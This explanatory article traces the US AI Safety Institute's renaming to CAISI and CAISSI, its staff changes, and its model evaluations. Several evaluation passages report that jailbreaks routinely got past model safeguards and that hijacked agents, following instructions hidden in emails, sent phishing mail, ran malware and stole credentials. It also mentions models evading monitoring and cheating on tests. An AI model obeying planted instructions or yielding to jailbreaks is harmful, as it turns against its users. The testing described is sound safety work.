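# The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025, and who has led it

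## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and who had left before it was renamed?

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office that tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and wrote guidance for the companies building them. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a Trump appointee, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). At least three of the institute's seven original leaders left in early 2025, before the first renaming.

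### Origins and legal position

The institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed at the end of October 2023. Section 4.1 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely. NIST was also to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to help provide testing environments. The compulsory part was section 4.2, which told the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on the training of very large models, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of their own safety tests. That power belonged to the Secretary and rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Neither section mentions a safety institute.

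The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute a few days later, timed to coincide with the AI Safety Summit in Britain. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would help write standards for testing AI models and for making them safe and secure. It would also work on standards for identifying content made with AI, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. Congress never authorized the institute or gave it a budget, as the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk about his nine months on its staff. Commerce paid for it out of what Reich called "couch change," and the team stayed small. Stanford lent Reich to the government at no cost, under a law that lets outside institutions pay for people to work as federal employees.

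The institute could test and advise but could not regulate, because Congress had given it no authority to bind companies. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented this limit as an advantage. In an interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said that existing regulators could already deal with AI in areas such as lending and hiring decisions. The institute concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which were changing so quickly that it had to be nimble. It carried out testing, wrote guidance and did research, each meant to inform the others. In July 2024 it published draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, all of them optional.

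Companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Reich argued that a government test let a developer say credibly that it was not the only one evaluating its models, and might help protect it from liability. This incentive also worried Reich, because the public could mistake a narrow test for government approval of the model. Reich said staff were "always at pains" to explain that they did not certify models as safe.

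### The 2024 agreements and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institute relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for giving the institute major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart, then called the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

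That autumn Anthropic gave both institutes temporary access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released on October 22. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might have held the model back. They then corrected the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings. The corrections mattered because ordinary users have months to learn how to get the most out of a model, so a clumsy test would understate what it can do. Even so, the institutes expected users to discover techniques that the testers had missed.

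In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a set of tools and proposed a command, which the testers' software ran in a sealed virtual computer. The output went back to the model, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. For comparison, they also tested the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

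In biology, the American institute tested the model on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared it with human experts. The model did clearly worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It roughly matched them on tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences, where it had software tools to help. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

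The cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. In the American test, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges and solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model. UK AISI chose its own 47 challenges, most of them privately written. On the 14 at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice," the new model solved 36% and the best comparison model 29%. Each gap is a single challenge, with the new model solving 13 against 14 in the American test and five against four in the British one. The results suggest that the model was about as capable as its contemporaries, but they are little evidence of which was better at hacking.

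*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a shorter summary by US AISI and UK AISI, gives the main results for the other two areas. One American test asked the model to improve other AI models, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved. It averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 64% for the best comparison model. The American testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI, which also used jailbreaks of its own, routinely got around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

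Anthropic received the findings before it released the model, and the public received them on November 19, four weeks after the release. The technical report warns against treating the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release," and it sets no pass mark. The testers could tell Anthropic that the safeguards had failed, but the company decided whether to release the model.

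### The seven original leaders

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly and a chief technology officer in February 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Five more appointments followed in April (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

| Name | Post | Main duties | Background |
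|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Running the institute and coordinating with the rest of government | White House economic adviser who helped shape the executive order |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief Technology Officer | Leading the main technical programs | NIST scientist who led work on its AI Risk Management Framework |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI Safety | Designing and conducting tests of frontier models | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly at OpenAI |
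| Adam Russell | Chief Vision Officer | Strategy and its public presentation | Head of an AI research division at the University of Southern California |
| Mara Campbell | Acting Chief Operating Officer and Chief of Staff | Staff and operations | Commerce Department manager |
| Rob Reich | Senior Advisor | Relations with civil society groups | Stanford professor |
| Mark Latonero | Head of International Engagement | Work with other governments and standards bodies | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |

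### Departures in early 2025

Reich left first, on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* had given the length of the stay as nine months, which is how long it lasted. Reich considered staying on, but the job was using up a sabbatical, and Reich wanted the remaining months for other projects. Reich described the decision as voluntary but also mentioned uncertainty about the institute's future, so the change of government played some part in it.

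Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office. The repeal did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, but it left the institute without the policy it had been set up to support. NIST also had no permanent director at the time, because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute.

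On January 30, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, announced that Tabassi would become director of its AI and emerging technology program on March 10. She said she took the job for the chance to "combine my technical expertise with strategic foresight" in research and policy (Brookings, 2025). The announcement gives her title as NIST's chief AI advisor and does not mention the institute. In March, Reich called Christiano the institute's chief technology officer, so Tabassi may have given up that post before she left NIST. The date of any handover is not public.

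Kelly left on February 5, a year after her appointment, and announced it on LinkedIn. She wrote, "I am confident that AISI's future is bright" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). In another passage, quoted by Meyer, she praised the staff's technical skill and looked forward to their future work. Neither passage gives a reason for leaving. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, noted Kelly's strong ties to the Biden administration and her part in writing the order that Trump had just revoked. Those ties make a political explanation plausible, but it is an inference from her career. Kelly later became Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Anthropic was one of the two companies that had signed testing agreements during her tenure. The profile gives no starting date, so it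 doesn't show whether she already had the job when she resigned.

It is less clear when, or whether, the others left. ISI's biography *Adam Russell* refers to Russell's time at the institute in the past tense but gives no end date. Campbell and Latonero have no public departure dates, and either may still have been there in June 2025. Christiano apparently still had his role in March, when Reich described it in the present tense. According to Reich, a few other people had also left by choice, and the vast majority of those hired under Biden were still working there.

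### The Paris summit and the threatened cuts

Days after Kelly's exit, the institute missed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the British meeting where the Biden administration had introduced it. The White House sent Vice President JD Vance and two science advisers but cancelled the trips of Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including the institute's representatives. Sources quoted in Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff* cautioned that the absence probably reflected a department still in transition. The American delegation's tone also suggested a change of policy. Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

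A greater danger came from a general drive to shrink the federal workforce. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office had sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing probationary employees, who are much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. Probationary employees include recent hires and some people who have changed jobs or been promoted. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation because the office was so new, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

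On February 19, reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) put the number at 497 and treated deep cuts to the institute as settled. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was less certain, reporting that institute staff "could also face cuts" and that, according to some sources, officials had not yet decided how extensive the dismissals would be. Advocates objected immediately. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the cuts would save little money and do immense harm to national security. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. The plan also seemed inconsistent with the views of Lutnick, the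 incoming secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier.

The cuts that followed were far smaller. On March 3 NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handled semiconductor subsidies. Axios (2025) reported that no technical staff were among them. The personnel office also revised its memo to say that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone. Reich, an outside observer, saw no sign of a deliberate decision to cut the institute. The fear was that blunt cuts to probationary staff might "unintentionally disembowel" it. This is consistent with the threat's origin in a government-wide rule about employment status.

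On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the change was expected within days. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said that, under the draft, the office would keep largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Lutnick announced a different name in June, without the word "safety."

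## What did the June 2025 reorganization change on paper, and how did the AI safety community react?

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. Days earlier, Axios had reported that the new name would be the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership." The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) does not mention that name or explain why the word "safety" was dropped. Lutnick kept the office within NIST and gave it six tasks. Much of the list continued the institute's existing work, but safety was no longer the office's stated purpose.

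### Lutnick's statement and the six tasks

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." He gave no examples. The complaint fits the institute poorly, because its guidance was optional and Trump had already repealed the compulsory reporting rule in Biden's order. Paulo Carvão, a technology policy fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, also wrote in *From safety to secure innovation*, published the next day, that the language was somewhat contradictory. Lutnick wanted to free companies from standards while holding their systems to "our national security standards."

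The center was to be the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Its six tasks were to:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks."
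3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence that could come from using adversaries' AI, including backdoors (hidden features that let an outsider misuse a system).
5. Develop and run tests with other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
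6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology, and work for US "dominance" of international AI standards.

The list gave the center no new power over companies.

### Comparison with the 2024 strategic vision

Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had released the institute's aims in May 2024, at the start of an international AI summit in Seoul. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the institute worked from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the organizations working on them.

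The table compares that vision with Lutnick's list. The 2024 column also includes the institute's agreements with companies and its interest in AI-generated content, neither of which comes from the vision.

| Subject | The institute in 2024 | CAISI in June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Understand and reduce the risks of AI in order to gain its benefits | Help industry harness and secure commercial AI | Safety dropped as the aim |
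| Voluntary agreements | Signed with Anthropic and OpenAI | To be made with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Testing | Advanced models, for "potential and emerging risks" | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks | Kept but narrowed |
| Guidelines | Evaluation and reducing risks | Measuring and improving security | Kept, with security as the focus |
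| Adversaries' AI | Not among the three goals | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Other governments | A network of safety institutes sharing research | Opposing foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of standards | Cooperation replaced by competition |
| Wider social harms | Telling AI-generated content from real content; work with civil society | Not mentioned | Dropped |

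Some of these gaps may mean little, because Raimondo released a strategy with a statement of philosophy, while Lutnick released a list of tasks. Leaving a subject off the list did not forbid staff to work on it. But their aims clearly differed. Raimondo argued that "safety fosters innovation," and that reducing risks would therefore help the industry, while Lutnick treated earlier standards as having held it back.

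The international work changed more in purpose than in amount. The institute already had a head of international engagement and was helping to build a network that included Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union's AI office, although Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described a "new international focus." Nextgov also noted that Elizabeth Kelly, the director who had left in February, talked in 2024 about watermarking, or marking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. Lutnick's list mentions neither the network nor watermarking.

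### What "demonstrable risks" could include

Lutnick's statement does not define "demonstrable risks." It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but the words "such as" leave room for others. The phrase could cover only harms that someone has already shown to be possible, or it could include any dangerous ability that a test can reveal, such as breaking into a protected computer. The institute's 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fit the broader reading, since they measured the model's skill in biology and hacking.

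The reference to national security in the same task probably excludes more than the word "demonstrable" does. Researchers can demonstrate that a hiring program is biased, for example, but few people would call that a threat to national security.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it, fits less clearly into the six tasks. Nobody can safely demonstrate the whole event in advance, but testers can measure abilities that would make it more likely, such as avoiding monitoring or doing AI research without human help. In 2024 the institute tested something close to the second ability when it asked Claude to improve other AI models. None of the six tasks requires such tests, so a director could leave them out, or could include them as tests of a national security risk.

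The fourth task does refer to "covert, malicious behavior," but only in adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its own developer would fall outside it. The introduction to the list is broader and commits the department to finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad." Staff later took up at least one related subject, cheating on tests of AI agents, in a research post on the office's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording therefore allowed work on models that behave in ways their testers did not intend, but gave it no special priority.

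### Reactions in June and July 2025

The best-documented responses came more from policy analysts and advocates than from the researchers who test models. These analysts and advocates mostly agreed about what was on the list of CAISI's tasks but disagreed about how much it mattered that the word "safety" was missing.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He thought the attention to security weaknesses and to both domestic and foreign models showed that the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand." He had reacted similarly in February, when Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's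 name, saying that the title could change but "the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

The table above supports Carson on testing, agreements and guidelines, but less so on the purpose of the work, which matters because a small office cannot test everything. Carson's view also depended on lawmakers giving the center enough resources and authority. ARI noted that the president's budget proposal would maintain funding for AI research. Days earlier, however, Axios had reported that the administration wanted to cut NIST's budget, and had suggested that funding would be a better guide to the government's priorities than a name. The center was still small in November 2026, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

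Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, disagreed with Carson. They argued that the government had moved from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public toward speed and global competition. They used "security" to mean the technical and operational side of AI, which is well documented and measurable, and "safety" to also include long-term risks and a commitment to prevent catastrophic harm. An office that tests only for security could do its job well and still miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

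Defenders of the change could answer that a small office should begin with what it can measure, and that a focus on security does not exclude the worst outcomes, since hacking and biological weapons could also cause catastrophes. This answer is reasonable for the three named examples, but it does not address loss of control, where measurement methods are less mature and someone has to pay to develop them. Carvão and colleagues asked the center to preserve long-term safety research for this kind of reason. They also wanted it to be open about how it set standards and to give academics and the public a way to take part.

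Their complaint that the government had ignored the public is weaker. They analyzed 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan, the administration's planned AI strategy. Close to 94% of the civil society responses focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored what they called accelerationism, meaning faster development with few restrictions. The comments came from people who chose to write in, and they concerned national AI policy as a whole. They show what organized groups wanted from that policy, but they don't measure public opinion on the institute's name or duties.

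Carvão and colleagues also saw the influence of industry. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to consider "reimagining" the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. The center's role as industry's main contact closely resembles that proposal, but this does not prove that OpenAI caused the change, and the institute was already dealing directly with developers. The proposal could also improve safety. OpenAI wanted the office to coordinate expertise from across the national security agencies, which could help testers examine more thoroughly what information about weapons a model can provide. But an office whose job is to help companies may hesitate to publish results that embarrass them.

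The Commerce Department presented the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science," but few outside the administration called the new focus an outright improvement. Carvão came close in a June 4 piece, a month before the more critical article, saying the change might be "a positive step" toward standards developed with industry and finding the emphasis on standards and AI diplomacy reassuring. Carvão mainly asked Congress to write the center's mission into law and fund it permanently, and ended by asking whether security would be enough.

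The new work on foreign AI had support in both parties before Lutnick announced it. In late May, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China sent him a letter stressing the institute's importance in "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress in AI, according to *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. There is also a practical case for this work, since Americans can download and use Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and no voluntary agreement with an American developer would reveal a backdoor in one of them.

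A safety advocate could object that time spent on Chinese models is time taken from the most capable American ones. Whether that happened depends on how the center divided its staff, which the list does not show. The political benefit is clearer. CSET noted that the institute had seemed to be in limbo since Trump repealed Biden's order and Kelly resigned. On June 3, the secretary publicly gave the office a job.

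### The consortium's new name in May 2026

On May 29, 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it had announced in 2023 to bring outside organizations into its work on AI measurement. More than 280 organizations took part. According to The National, the consortium's original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy AI." NIST said the renamed NIST AI Consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan and saw it as part of a trend away from safety.

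The consortium's planned work only partly fits that description. Three of its six task groups deal directly with risks. One develops tools to assess AI's risks and effects, and another works with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The third, on chemical and biological security, is a group NIST restarted from the old consortium. The other three cover draft testing standards, evaluation methods and templates for documenting AI systems.

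NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, which implies they had slowed or stopped. In chemical and biological security, at least, NIST was planning more work under the new name than the consortium had recently done under the old one. The change was still more than cosmetic, since NIST required existing members to sign an amendment accepting it, and promoting American products is a commercial goal that could conflict with impartial testing.

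### From CAISI to CAISSI

The center's second renaming followed an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also held a vote on social media, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

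AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order uses the term much more broadly, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). It covers everything federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Existing laws, regulations and contracts kept their wording. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. Until Congress acts, a simple prediction program counts as Super Intelligence, and the center's new name does not require it to focus on superhuman systems or the risk of losing control of them.

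NIST last modified its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, the day after the order. The center's new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order explains the new term but not the rearranged words or the addition of "Advancing," since a direct substitution would have produced "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation."

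The six tasks on the CAISSI page are almost identical to Lutnick's. NIST changed "AI" to "SI" throughout. In the first and sixth tasks, it also replaced references to its Information Technology Laboratory, previously the center's named partner on standards, with "NIST staff." This could affect the division of work inside NIST, but it does not change what the center is supposed to do. The tasks still include "demonstrable risks," with the same three examples, as well as the voluntary agreements, the search for backdoors and the opposition to foreign regulation.

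Even the vocabulary change was incomplete. The page still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI, and its research post still refers to "AI." Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, also found both terms on the State and Energy Departments' websites in December.

When the office was renamed in June 2025, Lutnick removed safety as its stated aim and added duties concerning foreign AI. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, gave it a name that sounded far more ambitious but left its duties unchanged. The office's name is therefore a poor guide to its formal duties. Those duties also don't fully describe its work, since evaluations were still on its list of tasks in November 2026, by which time the center had stopped publishing its results.

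## Did the center's testing work change in practice?

The center kept testing AI models after June 2025, but its public reports switched from American models to Chinese ones. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing assessments. It resumed reports on Chinese models in July and issued new guidance in October, so an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8 went too far in saying the center had stopped publishing its research.

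### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On September 30, 2025, the center published a comparison of American models with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Private benchmarks are useful because developers cannot train models on the answers.

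The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Across the 13 performance benchmarks, one American model did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were more lopsided. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. That ratio doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests,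 compared with 8% for the American models.

The center also tested for political content, which the institute had not done in its 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Staff thought the weaknesses mattered more because use of Chinese models was growing, with downloads of DeepSeek's models up nearly 1,000% since January.

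The report's results support the claim that three DeepSeek models were less capable and easier to misuse than four American ones. Lutnick went further, saying the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." Much of the testing resembled the institute's work in 2024, which also measured hacking, software skills and resistance to jailbreaks, but the choice of models and the secretary's use of the results had changed.

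### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

The next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on May 1, 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Staff used a method from educational testing, treating the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. They estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success was σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model therefore succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Staff compared V4 Pro's estimated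 ability with those of earlier American models and placed it close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months. The center had good reason to trust its higher figure, because it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results and two of them used tasks that were not public. But the gap varied greatly by subject. On one mathematics benchmark, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 100%. V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on rewriting software in another programming language, and an estimated 32% against 71% on hacking. The center weighted five fields equally, and a different weighting would have produced a different number of months.

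The report also showed that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. That result suited Lutnick's message less well, so staff could evidently still publish findings that favored a Chinese developer.

### New agreements and the "more than forty" evaluations

Four days later, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later in May, the department removed the section of its website describing the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer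 that it was still testing frontier models, and the removal does not show that the agreements had ended.

Most of that testing was private. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described "a public track record of more than forty evaluations," but "public" is almost certainly wrong. Between June 2025 and June 2026 the center published the three evaluations of Chinese models described above, and the institute had published only a few reports before that. If the figure is right, the center must have left most of those evaluations unpublished.

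There is other evidence that American developers were cooperating. In the summer of 2026 the center tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary users could not do. It published the scores only as points of comparison in reports on Chinese models. Since June 2025, every model evaluation on NIST's list of the center's news has been about a Chinese developer. The center had therefore stopped publishing separate reports on American models well before anyone ordered it to stop publishing.

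### The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retold the story, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The center was expected to continue testing internally and sharing its work with other agencies.

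Trump had signed the executive order on June 2. It invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It also directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

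The security argument is strongest for unreleased American models, since a detailed report could show attackers what a model can do or how to defeat its safeguards. It is weaker for the reports the center had been publishing, which gave overall scores for Chinese models that anyone could download. Britain was also publishing hacking scores for the leading American models, so the American center could not keep that kind of information secret by withholding its own results. In May, Digital Today reported UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest tasks and Mythos on 68.6%.

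Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported a role for the NSA and wanted the two offices to work together. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible," which would still let it withhold sensitive results.

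### What the center published afterwards

The center resumed public assessments on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. Its work on guidance followed a separate schedule. The center took comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026, and issued two more guidance documents in the autumn.

| Date | Event or publication | Type |
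|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Evaluation |
| November 2025 (date of testing) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Evaluation |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Evaluation |
| June 9, 2026 | Press reports the instruction to stop | Halt |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Evaluation |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Evaluation |
| Between mid-August and mid-October 2026 | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | Evaluation |
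| October 16, 2026 | Handling incidents with AI agents | Guidance |
| November 24, 2026 | Measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities | Draft guidance |

The administration may have relaxed the instruction, or it may never have meant it to cover Chinese models. CAISI gave no explanation when it published the GLM-5.2 results.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was detailed and fairly favorable to the Chinese model. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused to help write working attacks on software across ten test tasks.

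Six days later, the center and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ahead of Moonshot's planned release of the model's weights. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, which the best models did about 20 times. The report also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

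Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He knew the center was publishing again, since he cited its Kimi K3 report, but he complained that its latest reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship, as the AI Action Plan had asked (Khanna, 2026). He asked why officials had blocked reports, whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would handle the security risks of Chinese models while the center had no permanent director. The deadline for answers was September 1.

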